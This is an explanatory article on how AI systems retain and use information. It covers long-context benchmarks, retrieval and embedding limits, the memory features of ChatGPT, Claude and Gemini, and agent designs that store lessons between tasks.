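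Graphwalks tests whether a model can combine information from across its context. The context lists links between thousands of meaningless codes, and the model has to follow the links outwards from a starting point or name every code that links directly to a given one. Scores run up to 100, and models lose points for both missing and wrong codes. The results in the table come from Anthropic's own tests, as reported by Agentpedia, a site for developers. OpenAI's models did worse on texts longer than 128,000 tokens. For texts of that length, LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k* lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4%, Claude Opus 4.6 at 61.5% and Claude Mythos Preview at 80%.

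Chroma points out that a longer Graphwalks text contains a larger network, which makes the problem itself harder. Mythos 5's fall from 91.1 to 79.4 therefore doesn't measure the effect of length alone. The test may still be realistic for a learner on the job, since six months of correspondence contain more connections than one week's.

Newer models still have trouble combining facts from real documents. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* tests them on long, fragmented medical records of the kind that insurance staff review. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, followed by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 41.7%. Some of the difficulty may come from the medical content, so a fair test of length would also require testing the models on only the relevant pages, as Chroma did with its chat histories.

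Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5, released in mid-2026, stays focused across millions of tokens in long tasks. That is more than its context window holds, so the model must have relied on notes or summaries for part of the work. The result is encouraging for long jobs, but it doesn't show that the model can use millions of tokens at once.

Several of the failures from 2025 have persisted, at least in smaller models. In November 2026, *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* reported that Qwen3-4B, a small model, fell from 30.6% on NoLiMa at 4,000 tokens to 4% at 32,000. Distractors also still lower scores. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the right passage in the context and added other passages. Related passages lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random ones, and the difference grew with the number of passages added.

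### Can a model learn a rule from a document?

Most long-context tests don't require a model to learn anything. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025), a Stanford leaderboard, uses five tasks from existing benchmarks. They involve answering questions about documents, understanding and summarising novels, and finding an earlier reply in a conversation. A model could do well on all five without learning a new skill.

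Mai and Attia also list MTOB, the source of the Kalamang task, among the available benchmarks. Kalamang has fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online, so a model has to get most of what it needs from the supplied material. Even so, a good score is hard to interpret, because a grammar book contains many translated sentences as well as rules, and a model can earn part of its score by imitating the sentences. A cleaner test would supply the rules without examples, then the examples without rules, and compare the results. The experiments with invented grammars described earlier measured learning from examples only.

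The best recent evidence that models can learn new rules within a session comes from ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. When the test appeared in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1%. OpenAI later reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. In November, Mowshowitz quoted results from ARC Prize, which runs the test, showing that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

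This remarkable improvement counts against the idea that frozen weights prevent a model from learning anything really new. Unlike an editor's work, though, a small game has few, consistent rules and gives quick feedback on each move.

### Why does accuracy fall with length?

Patel asked Amodei about the decline because it threatens the plan to fit six months of work into a context window. Amodei replied that the decline may occur because a developer trains a model on short contexts and then lets users run it on longer ones. He treats this, too, as an engineering problem. Dorovatas and colleagues cite Chroma's results as one reason not to rely on context alone, but that reason is temporary if Amodei is right.

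In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel took the same remark as a sign that skills learned on short contexts may not carry over to long ones. This strengthened his doubt that practice on short tasks prepares a model for months of work. He admitted that he might be reading too much into what Amodei said. He may be, because training a model on million-token texts doesn't necessarily give it practice at work that takes months.

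Du and colleagues' results partly support Amodei. When they blocked attention to the filler, only the distance between the information and the question changed. They think a bias in training makes models handle long distances badly. Adjusting how a model represents positions also helps. In the November study, it raised the average NoLiMa score of another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 28.5% to 46.1%, although accuracy still fell as length increased.

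But the length of the longest text in training cannot be the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 has an advertised window of 128,000 tokens, but with the filler blocked it lost 11 points on the addition task at under 4,000 tokens. A developer may need to train a model on many problems that depend on distant information, not just on a few very long texts.

Another explanation is that the rest of the text gets in the way. According to The Decoder's *Yet another study finds that overloading LLMs with information leads to worse results* (2025), Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind explained that a model has to divide its attention across everything in its context. The softmax function described earlier makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the right token scores 10 points higher than each of n irrelevant ones. Its share of the attention is

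e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n)

The right token's share of attention is 96% with 1,000 irrelevant tokens, 18% with 100,000 and 2% with a million. A real model has many attention heads and can learn to produce larger differences in score, so it won't necessarily lose information this quickly. Distractors are a harder problem, because a misleading token with the same score as the right one takes an equal share at any length.

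This could explain why blank spaces hurt Llama's performance even when the information was right next to the question. It can't explain the losses after Du and colleagues blocked the filler, since blocked tokens get no attention. So at least two things seem to cause the losses in small models.

Mistakes in the context may be worse than irrelevant text. The Decoder also mentions research by Microsoft and Salesforce that found that models are unstable in longer conversations. A wrong guess on Monday morning stays in the context and can still influence the model's work that afternoon, even after the editor corrects it.

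### How to tell the explanations apart

To test Amodei's explanation, a developer could train otherwise identical models on different mixtures of text lengths, then give them all the same problems at a million tokens. If the models trained on enough long texts kept their accuracy, he would be right that the problem is one of engineering. If their accuracy fell as much as the other models' did, training on longer texts would not fix the problem.

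To test for distraction, researchers would need to keep the number of tokens fixed and change the content, for example by comparing blank filler, unrelated text, related text and a record of the model's own mistakes. They would also need to check whether the model found the right passage. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to a million characters and requires models to cite the planted sentence as well as answer the question. In one version, a second planted sentence contradicts common knowledge, which shows whether a model relies on the text or on what it learned in training.

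Testing Patel's concern requires a longer job as well as a longer text. A developer could choose a model that reads a million tokens without losing accuracy but was trained only on tasks that take a few hours. The developer could then give it a job that lasts several months and whose records fit in its context window. If the model did not improve at the job, better long-context training would have solved only part of the problem.

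A little evidence suggests that training on short material can carry over to longer material. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to choose which of its own layers to update as it read a series of texts. The skill it learned on shorter series also worked on longer ones. But the texts did not depend on what the model had done before, whereas an editor's assistant in its sixth month has to work with the results of decisions it made in its first.

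## What can a retrieval store supply, and what does it miss?

A retrieval store fetches only the passages that seem relevant, which avoids much of the cost and unreliability of a very long context. It can hold years of documents cheaply, but a lesson stored there has no effect unless a search finds it.

### From question to passage

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, used a fairly typical version:

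1. Software splits the documents into chunks of 1,000 tokens. Each chunk repeats the last 300 tokens of the one before, so that a passage at the boundary is less likely to be cut in half.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a vector. Its training has taught it to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns that into a vector too. The software scores it against each chunk's vector, as attention scores a query against a key, and keeps the 20 chunks with the highest scores.
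4. A second model, called a reranker, reads the question alongside each of the 20 chunks and picks the best four. It judges relevance better because it sees both texts at once, but it is too slow to run on a whole collection.
5. The harness puts the four chunks into the context with the question, and the language model answers.

Split this way, the 35 million tokens of a year's office work would make about 50,000 chunks. If each vector held 1,024 four-byte numbers, the index would take about 205 MB, compared with 11.5 TB for the same year in Llama 3 70B's KV cache. Each question would add only about 4,000 tokens to the context, however large the store became.

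Other systems match words instead of vectors. The best-known formula, BM25, ranks a document higher if it contains more of the query's words, especially rare ones. Many systems combine both methods.

### Search by agents

An agent that can run commands can search files without an index. It can use grep, which lists every line containing a given word or pattern, then open a file, read around the match and search again. An agent helping an editor might search the style manual for "numerals", find a cross-reference to units of measurement, and look that up next.

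*Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared vector search with command-line tools on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions about a fixed collection of documents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 69% correctly with vector search, at a cost of $1,440, and 80% with command-line tools, at a cost of $1,016. The improvement came mainly from searching more precisely within the documents it found and checking details against them, rather than from finding more of the right documents.

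*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared grep with vector search on 116 questions about long chat histories, and the results were less clear-cut. When search results went straight into the context, grep beat vector search with every combination of model and harness. When the results went into a file that the agent had to open, vector search won in five of ten combinations. With grep, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% in one harness and 76.7% in another. The higher-scoring harness also gave the model 15 vector search results before it started, so its grep score was not due to grep alone.

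Command-line search also becomes unstable on very large collections. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DR-DCI*, found that as they enlarged a collection from 100,000 documents to 10 million, commands timed out and broad searches returned too much. Their agent instead uses an ordinary retriever to pull promising documents into a working folder, then searches that folder with grep. A publishing house's own files would probably be few enough to search directly.

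### What a store does well

If the publishing house replaces its style manual on Monday, the assistant can use the new one in its next search. According to *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026), updating a fact in an external knowledge base takes virtually no resources because nobody has to retrain the model. Deletion is similarly simple, provided no copies remain in notes or logs.

The software can also limit each search to documents the user is allowed to open. If a freelancer doesn't have access to authors' contracts, for example, the freelancer's searches won't return them. A model trained on those contracts might reveal their contents to anyone who used it.

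*To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in weights is hard to trace to a source. A retrieved passage, by contrast, can come with a link that the editor can check. The link doesn't prove that the answer is right or complete. In one test in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, models had to cite two sentences from a long text. GPT-4o cited the main one 71.3% of the time and the other only 20.9%. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will faithfully quote it, according to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026).

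### Compared with fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues tested three small models on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024, which happened after the models' training. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Nothing added | Retrieval | Trained on the articles | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6% | 65.4% | 32.0% | 81.3% |
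| Llama 2 7B | 27.8% | 67.2% | 32.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained to follow instructions | 32.6% | 75.3% | 39.2% | 88.4% |

Retrieval did far better than training on the same kind of raw text. Training on questions and answers did best, but that comparison favours fine-tuning, because the training questions came from the same passages as the test questions. A developer would have to write questions about every fact in advance, whereas retrieval needs only the articles. The models are also old, but the poor result for raw text fits earlier research. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises that research as showing that models learn new facts slowly from fine-tuning and may start to make things up.

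### Compared with a long context

Retrieval often finds only some of the facts needed to answer a question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* used questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. The ten best chunks contained at least one of the facts for 82% of questions, but all the facts for only 19%. On a sample of 50 questions, GPT-5 answered 60% correctly from these chunks and 86% when its context held all the necessary articles and 20 others.

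That gap exaggerates the advantage of long context, because the retriever had to search 609 articles while the long-context model always received the right ones. In a fairer test, both methods used the same 11 research papers for each question. Long context still scored higher with all five leading models, by 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, though on only 38 answerable questions. One reason is that the questions identified a paper by its author or a few words of its title, and a chunk from the middle of a paper usually contains neither.

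*Route Before Retrieve* (2026) describes LaRA, a benchmark of 11 models in which long contexts were better for reasoning and comparison, and retrieval was better for detecting made-up content and declining to answer. Putting all the documents in the context window will often give better answers if they fit and the cost is acceptable, but an archive of several years won't fit.

### Combinations that one vector cannot reach

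Suppose each embedding is a single number, so that every document is a point on a line. Documents A, B and C are at 1, 2 and 3. A query is also a point, and the search returns the two nearest documents. A query below 2 returns A and B, a query above 2 returns B and C, and a query at exactly 2 returns B and either A or C, which tie. No query returns both A and C, even if those are the two the editor needs.

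A second dimension solves this. If B moves far enough off the line, a query halfway between A and C is closest to those two. But larger collections contain many more combinations. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a lower limit on the number of dimensions, d. Suppose that for every set of k documents out of n, some query must score all of that set at least 2γ higher than any other document. Then

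(number of possible sets) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

Each set of documents needs its own query vector. The gap in scores keeps these vectors apart, so only a limited number fit in a space with d dimensions. With a gap of γ = 0.1 and a million documents, sets of two need at least 12 dimensions, sets of 100 need at least 425, and sets of 1,000 need at least 3,296. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions.

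Weller and colleagues also built a test set called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing what an invented person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?" Each question has two correct documents, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair from a group of 46 documents. The best single-vector models struggled to get even 20% of the correct documents into their top 100. BM25 scored almost perfectly, but its score fell by 89% when the researchers replaced the items with synonyms in a smaller version of the test.

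LIMIT does not show that the theorem causes these failures. Weller and colleagues could fit the 46 documents into 12 dimensions by adjusting the vectors directly, yet models with thousands of dimensions failed. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) points out that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough to separate sets of k documents, so pairs need only five, although the gaps in score may be tiny. The largest possible gaps require a number of dimensions proportional to k log n, where n is the number of documents, so the requirement grows slowly as documents are added.

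Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, trace the problem to how models encode the query. They kept the document vectors fixed and used the known answers to calculate a good query vector for each question. Searching with these query vectors found at least 95% of the right documents on nearly all of 20 data sets, while trained models rarely found more than half. The document vectors could therefore support accurate retrieval, but the models could not turn a new question into the right query vector.

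Multi-vector models keep a vector for each token. They match each query token with its best counterpart in the document and add up the scores. On the 46-document version of LIMIT, *UIBK-Embedding* (2026) reports that single-vector models found between 19% and 54% of the right documents, while two multi-vector models found 84% and 91%. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that some sets of queries need exponentially larger single vectors. Their examples combine several requirements, each with alternatives, such as a shirt that is red or blue and also cotton or linen. However, *NeoMME* (2026) notes that multi-vector storage grows with every token and that scoring takes more computation.

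Better ranking helps if the first search is broad enough. In the example on the line, the system could fetch all three documents and use a reranker to discard B. An agent could also search for A and C separately, if it recognized that the question had two parts. A long context removes this limit for any collection that fits in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given all 46 documents and all 1,000 questions at once and answered every question correctly.

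### Knowing when to look

The assistant may not search at all because nothing prompts it to, as with "7 chapters". A harness can search automatically with every message, but a search based on "Please tidy chapter 4" may miss a rule about numerals because the two don't resemble each other. Lu and colleagues describe a similar difficulty within a search, where the agent often needs a clue it hasn't found yet to write a narrow query.

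Developers can train a model to recognise when it needs to search. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) describes one such method, Self-RAG, which did well on tasks that require checking facts. Dorovatas and colleagues include the decision of when to search in their proposed memory system, but treat learning to make it well as a separate research problem. Developers can also show the model what the store contains. In *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026), Farhat, Desmond and Kyrillidis did this for an agent's own lessons, using an index of short entries that the model reads before each task.

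Letting an agent search the store helps only when something in its work prompts a question, and better ranking can't help if the agent never searches. A long context largely removes this limit, because the model can use what is in its context without deciding to search. The simplest solution for a few important rules is to keep them in the context all the time.

### Similar wording and useful lessons

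Suppose the author of a book about fishing once complained that the assistant had changed the numbers in a quotation. That complaint would be useful when the assistant later edits a book of interviews with politicians, but a search based on the new manuscript is more likely to return other texts about politics than to return the complaint.

A retriever can miss a relevant passage when connecting it to the question takes even a simple inference. One question in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* asks who cannot eat Brandade, a fish dish, and the text says only that Stuart is vegan. To cover everything needed for such questions in a text of a million characters, the retriever had to return more than 202,000 characters, about a fifth of the text.

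BRIGHT, one of the benchmarks Wikum and colleagues used, tests this directly. The relevant documents often share few words with the question. For a programming problem, the right result may be a different problem that needs the same technique. After fine-tuning, the better of two single-vector models found 98% of the right documents for its training questions but only 25% for new ones.

Search by agents helps considerably here. On a set of ranking tests that included parts of BRIGHT, Li and colleagues' agent scored 21.5 points higher than the best conventional retriever. An agent can work out which technique a problem needs and search for that. A reranker can make a similar judgement, but only about documents that the first search returned. A longer context can remove the need for that search, but NoLiMa showed that models also have trouble with text that doesn't share the question's words.

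### Knowledge without the skill to use it

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, studied an older design, the nearest-neighbour language model. Before each token, it searches a store for places where the preceding text was similar and checks which token came next there. It then mixes the two sets of probabilities:

p = λ × p(store) + (1 − λ) × p(model)

The store's share, λ, was between 0.1 and 0.3. With a store made from 3,940 mathematics textbooks, Llama 2 7B got better at predicting the text of such books, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 13.5%. When the correct answer was guaranteed to be among the retrieved items, Llama 3 8B still got slightly more than half of the questions wrong on two of three tests.

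This is weak evidence about current systems. The old design directly changed the probabilities of the next token, whereas in RAG the model can read a passage and reason about it. Current models also reason far better. But they can still fail when given the right text, as GPT-5 did on 14% of the news questions when it had all the necessary articles.

Better ranking and longer contexts do not remove this limit, because they only supply more or better text. Agentic search gives a capable model more chances to use its reasoning, but the reasoning ability still has to come from the model. *LongR* (2026) describes a model trained to consult the evidence in its context as it reasons. The model beat both ordinary retrieval and multi-round search on LongBench v2, a test of reasoning about long texts. The improvement came from reinforcement learning, which changed the model's weights.

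## What do the memory features of AI products do?

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save notes about their users and put some of these notes into the context of later conversations. Coding assistants keep similar notes in files. Users don't have to build a retrieval store or write a manual, but the product has to save the right information and use it at the right time.

### Three chat assistants

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all save information both on their own and when users ask them to. The details below come mainly from OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* and Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*.

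| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it keeps | A summary that it continually updates, or an older-style list of saved items | Short notes, one per topic | Items the user asked it to save, and details from past chats |
| When it uses them | When they seem likely to improve a reply | From the next conversation on | When they seem relevant to a request |
| Past chats | Draws on them when relevant | Searches them on request, on paid plans | Draws on them when relevant or on request |
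| Other sources | Uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail | Tasks in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, if they run in the cloud | Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube, if the user connects them |
| What the user can see | A summary that may leave things out | Every note | A summary sorted by category, with a history of changes |

Google added Gemini's memory summary only in November 2026 (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*). It is officially for adult subscribers in the United States, but Keverenge also found it on a free account outside the country.

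Gemini has the most material to choose from. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) explains that one person's emails and photos often exceed a million-token window by orders of magnitude, so Google's software picks out and condenses what a request seems to need. If a user asks for restaurants near the hotel on their next trip, the model searches their email for the booking and then looks at where they have eaten before.

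The companies also limit what the assistants save. Claude does not store notes about health, religion or politics unless the user turns this on, and it never stores government ID numbers or criminal history.

### One rule, three weeks later

Suppose the editor explains her rule about numbers to ChatGPT in early October, while using it to work on a chapter, but doesn't ask it to remember the rule.

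ChatGPT's first memory feature, from April 2024, would probably have missed a rule that a user mentioned in passing. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, that version made notes only during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as the word "remember". ChatGPT now also has a background process that reviews many past conversations and rewrites what it has stored about the user, so such a rule has a good chance of being saved.

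Three weeks later she opens a new chat, pastes in a chapter of a different book and asks ChatGPT to tidy it. ChatGPT searches her history only when it detects that something there might help. If it does search and finds the rule, the rule enters the context and the model writes "seven chapters". A list of sources under the reply may then link to the October conversation, which she can mark as irrelevant. If ChatGPT doesn't search, she gets "7 chapters" again, even though the rule is in its memory.

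Claude saves notes during a conversation. In an example from Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, a user mentions that a deadline has moved to September, and the next conversation starts with the new date. But each Claude project has a separate memory, so if the publishing house sets up one project per book, the editor may have to explain her rule again for every book.

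Removing a rule can take more work than adding it. In ChatGPT, the editor may have to delete both the saved memory and the chat in which she stated the rule. Deleting a conversation in Claude doesn't delete the notes that came from it. Google tells Gemini users to delete the relevant chats and disconnect any app that contains the information, because Gemini could otherwise find it again.

### Instruction files and a coding assistant's own notes

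Coding assistants make it easier to control when a rule reaches the model, because users can put the rule in an instruction file, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code or AGENTS.md, which several coding agents can read. Claude Code loads the main file in full at the start of every session and rereads it after compaction, so a rule in the file survives when the same rule in the conversation might not.

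Users can also tie an instruction to certain files. If the editor's manuscripts were in one folder, the harness could load her rule whenever Claude opened a file there. The rule would load without the model first having to identify "7 chapters" as a possible violation. For rules that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a hook, a command that the harness runs at a fixed point regardless of the model's output. After every edit, a hook could run a script that flags wrongly styled numbers.

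Claude Code also writes itself notes on the user's role and preferences, corrections and approved methods, decisions about current work, and where to find outside information. It is supposed to leave out anything it can work out from the code. The reason for an odd-looking optimisation, which Patel's summaries kept losing, belongs in these notes.

At the start of a session, Claude Code loads only the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index to the notes, whichever comes first. That is roughly 6,000 tokens, or 6% of Epoch AI's estimate for the text and thought in one working day. Claude opens the detailed notes when they seem relevant, so a lesson with a poor index entry may go unused. The notes also stay on one computer, so a colleague's copy of Claude Code doesn't have them.

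According to OpenAI's *Memories*, its coding agent Codex saves useful material from past sessions as notes in local files. It does this in the background and skips sessions that are very short or still active. An additional feature, Chronicle, draws on what has recently been on the user's screen. This could capture some of the work that nobody writes down, but only what appears on a screen.

### Dreaming

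An assistant that adds notes as it works eventually accumulates duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. Several companies now run a background job between sessions to clean these up, which both OpenAI and Anthropic call dreaming. *Anthropic tests 'auto dream' to clean up Claude Code's memory* (Sawers, 2026) reported an early version in March. Anthropic launched dreaming for developers' agents in May, and OpenAI released a new version for ChatGPT in June.

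Anthropic's *Dreams* describes its process in the most detail. A developer gives Claude an existing set of notes and the transcripts of up to 100 sessions. Claude reads them, merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries with the latest information and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. This can take a few minutes to a few hours. Claude produces a new set of notes and leaves the old set unchanged, so the developer can compare the two and discard the new one.

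Reading many sessions together can reveal patterns that no single session shows. If five editors at the publishing house each correct the same mistake once, a dream could identify a house rule. But if an editor asks for numerals throughout a cookery book, a dream that gives priority to the latest information might wrongly replace the general rule on numbers with this exception.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the completion rates of agents at Harvey, a legal AI company, rose about sixfold with dreaming in Harvey's own tests. The agents remembered things like workarounds for particular file types. Since a completion rate can't exceed 100%, the agents must have completed at most about 17% of these tasks before. The result suggests that notes can help a lot when an agent keeps failing for the same avoidable reason, but it is little evidence of how much they help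 agents that already do well.

### Does any product store a user's memories in the weights?

Anthropic's dreaming feature changes text but not the model's weights. Patel uses "dreaming" for a different process, in which a model would practise in simulations of a user's work and train on the results. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, written before Anthropic released its feature, he correctly guessed that it would only have the model write files for itself.

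He also wrote that no model had yet updated its weights while in use to learn different things for different users. In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google described their memory features in terms of saved text, summaries and searches, with no sign that this had changed.

Unless the user opts out, OpenAI may train on chats and on remembered details from personal accounts, and Google trains on prompts, replies and some of the summaries that Gemini draws on. But this training changes a model that all users share. Fine-tuning a model for one company is a separate process.

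### Testing what an assistant remembers

The best-known public test is *LongMemEval* (2024), from which Chroma took its questions about past conversations. It covers five abilities:

- recalling something the user said
- combining facts from several conversations
- reasoning about dates
- using the latest version of a fact that has changed
- declining to answer when the user never gave the information

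Strong models can now do well on questions of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 did so with a suitable harness in tests by Sen and colleagues, but it could search the complete history. An assistant that relies on notes can fail earlier, by not writing down the relevant fact.

OpenAI tests ChatGPT's memory as a whole, checking whether ChatGPT recalls facts about the user, follows their preferences and takes the passing of time into account. According to AESOP Academy (2026), the score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% with the 2025 system to 82.8% with the 2026 one. The error rate fell by almost half, but about one answer in six is still wrong.

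OpenAI's three goals don't include ChatGPT admitting that the user never told it something. This matters to the editor because an assistant that invents a house rule may do more damage than one that forgets a real rule. The goals also don't cover whether ChatGPT gets better at a job. In one of OpenAI's examples, ChatGPT suggests vegetarian meals to a vegetarian. This requires it to remember a fact and apply it, but it could already plan vegetarian meals.

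### Outdated and misapplied notes

A note that was correct when the assistant wrote it can become outdated. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks for dinner suggestions in Singapore and later, back home in California, asks for takeaway that is still open. ChatGPT lists all-night restaurants in Singapore. The new system is meant to change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

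The date is enough to correct that note, but not to detect other changes. Venkatachary warns that Gemini might suggest an anniversary dinner with a partner the user has since left. It might also recommend the sequel to a book the user returned the day after buying it, because Gemini found the receipt but missed the return.

Gemini can also rely too heavily on a true fact about the user, a problem Google calls "tunnel vision". It might fill a trip to Australia with coffee shops because the user likes coffee, or recommend only running socks because the user has a marathon coming up. It can also mistake someone else's interests for the user's. If a user buys heavy metal tickets for their brother, Gemini may start suggesting metal concerts to the user.

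For the publishing house, the equivalent would be an assistant that spells out the numbers in the editor's sales spreadsheet. Its note about her rule would be accurate but would leave out where the rule applies. A better note than "Spell out numbers up to ten" would be "In running text for our books, spell out whole numbers up to ten, except before units".

Corrections don't always work. In another of Google's examples, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later. Venkatachary says this happens more often with ambiguous prompts, and "usually" does imply that the user sometimes eats steak. But people often state preferences this way, and a good assistant would still suggest a different kind of restaurant first.

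### Preferences that are hard to write down

Anthropic advises people to write instructions concrete enough to check, such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". The rule about numbers meets this standard, but an editor's note telling the assistant to avoid smugness would not, because the assistant would have to guess what she means.

One partial solution is to check drafts against written standards. Spiral, a writing tool that Anthropic gives as an example, stores editorial principles and information about the user's voice in its memory. A separate grader scores each draft against them, and Spiral returns only the drafts that pass. The assistant can try again before the editor sees anything, but somebody still has to write the principles down.

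Examples may capture more than principles do. If the assistant can search past chats, it can put paragraphs that the editor rewrote into its context, as Patel did when his essay-writing model improved within a session, though it would still have to find the right ones.

### Do newer models use notes better?

Writing a useful note is hard for a model. It has to separate what it learned in this session from what it learned in training, then predict what information will be needed in a new session and how the model will interpret a few short sentences there. A more capable model should be better at this, and developers can train for it directly by rewarding notes that help in later sessions.

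Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the company's latest models write more complete and better organised notes, and choose more carefully what to remember for a task. OpenAI's higher recall score also suggests improvement, but that comparison covers the whole memory system, so a better model may not be the main reason for the gain.

New models can also make old notes obsolete. An editor might have told her assistant to check every number twice because an earlier version made mistakes. With a newer model, that note may only slow the assistant down. Claude Code has an audit command that looks for instructions written for older models, as well as files that contradict each other and references to files that no longer exist.

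## How do agents carry lessons from one task to the next?

The memory features of chat assistants mostly store facts about users. An agent also needs to remember how to do its work, such as which approach failed on a particular website. Researchers have built systems that write such lessons down and load them for later tasks. Most of these systems repeat the same loop:

1. The agent attempts a task.
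2. It gets feedback, such as an error message, a test result or another model's verdict.
3. A model works out a lesson from the attempt.
4. The software stores the lesson.
5. When a new task arrives, the software or the model selects stored lessons and puts them into the context.
6. The system revises or deletes lessons that turn out to be wrong, outdated or redundant.

### Four designs from 2023

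Later systems borrow heavily from four designs published in 2023, which stored events, critiques, code and conversations.

*Generative Agents* (2023) describes a simulated town of 25 characters, each run by a language model. The software logs everything a character notices or does. To choose which entries go into the context, it gives each one a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score shrinks by 0.5% for every hour of game time since the character last used the memory, so the score halves in about six days. The model rates the importance of each new memory from 1 to 10. It gave 2 to tidying a room and 8 to asking someone out on a date. Relevance is the similarity between the memory's vector and that of the current situation. The software rescales each measure so that the lowest value among the memories becomes 0 and the highest 1.

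Suppose the editor's assistant used this formula when she asked it to tidy a chapter, and had three memories to choose from:

| Memory | Hours since last use | Recency | Importance | Similarity | Rescaled scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spell out whole numbers up to ten | 200 | 0.37 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.27 + 0.50 + 1 | 1.77 |
| The author once threatened to withdraw the book | 400 | 0.13 | 9 | 0.30 | 0 + 1 + 0.33 | 1.33 |
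| The editor is away on Friday | 2 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.20 | 1 + 0 + 0 | 1.00 |

The rule about numbers comes first only because it resembles the request. If its similarity were 0.25, its total would fall to 1.27, and the author's threat would come first with 2.00. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memory systems still use this formula.

Two or three times a day, the model also generated general conclusions from a character's recent memories and added them to the log. When 100 people ranked the characters' answers to interview questions by believability, the full system got a rating of 29.9, compared with 26.9 without these conclusions and 21.2 without any memory. The study did not test whether the characters got better at anything.

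*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that stores critiques of its failed attempts. After each failure, a model reads the record of the attempt and writes down what went wrong and what to do instead. The agent then tries again with that text in its context, usually keeping only the last one to three critiques. In a text-based simulation of household chores, the agent solved 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of attempts, while an agent that retried without critiques stopped improving after six or seven. In a separate test on questions about Wikipedia articles, adding a critique raised accuracy by 8 percentage points more than adding only a record of the last attempt. However, the agent was always retrying the same task, so these results don't show that its lessons would help with a new one.

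Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, stores working code (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 writes a small program for each task, such as crafting a stone shovel, and revises it using error messages and feedback from the game. Once another copy of GPT-4 judges the task complete, Voyager adds the program to a library. For a new task, Voyager finds the five programs with the most relevant descriptions, and GPT-4 can combine them into a longer one.

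The researchers then put the agent into a new world with four unfamiliar tasks and gave it three attempts at each. It succeeded every time and needed 18 to 21 rounds of prompting on average. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts but needed 26 to 36 rounds. So the library mainly made the agent faster, and most of its ability to solve these tasks didn't come from the library.

*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) lets the model manage its own context, much as an operating system moves data between a computer's working memory and its disk. When the context is about 70% full, the software warns the model, which can then save important information to an outside store. When the context is full, the software replaces older messages with a summary. The complete messages stay in a database that the model can search.

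With MemGPT, GPT-4's accuracy on questions about earlier conversations rose from 32.1% to 92.5%. The comparison favoured MemGPT, because GPT-4 on its own saw only a summary of those conversations. MemGPT also depends on the model starting a search when one is needed. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "memory blindness" for cases in which an agent has archived a crucial fact and no longer has any sign that the fact exists.

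### A cheat sheet that the model rewrites

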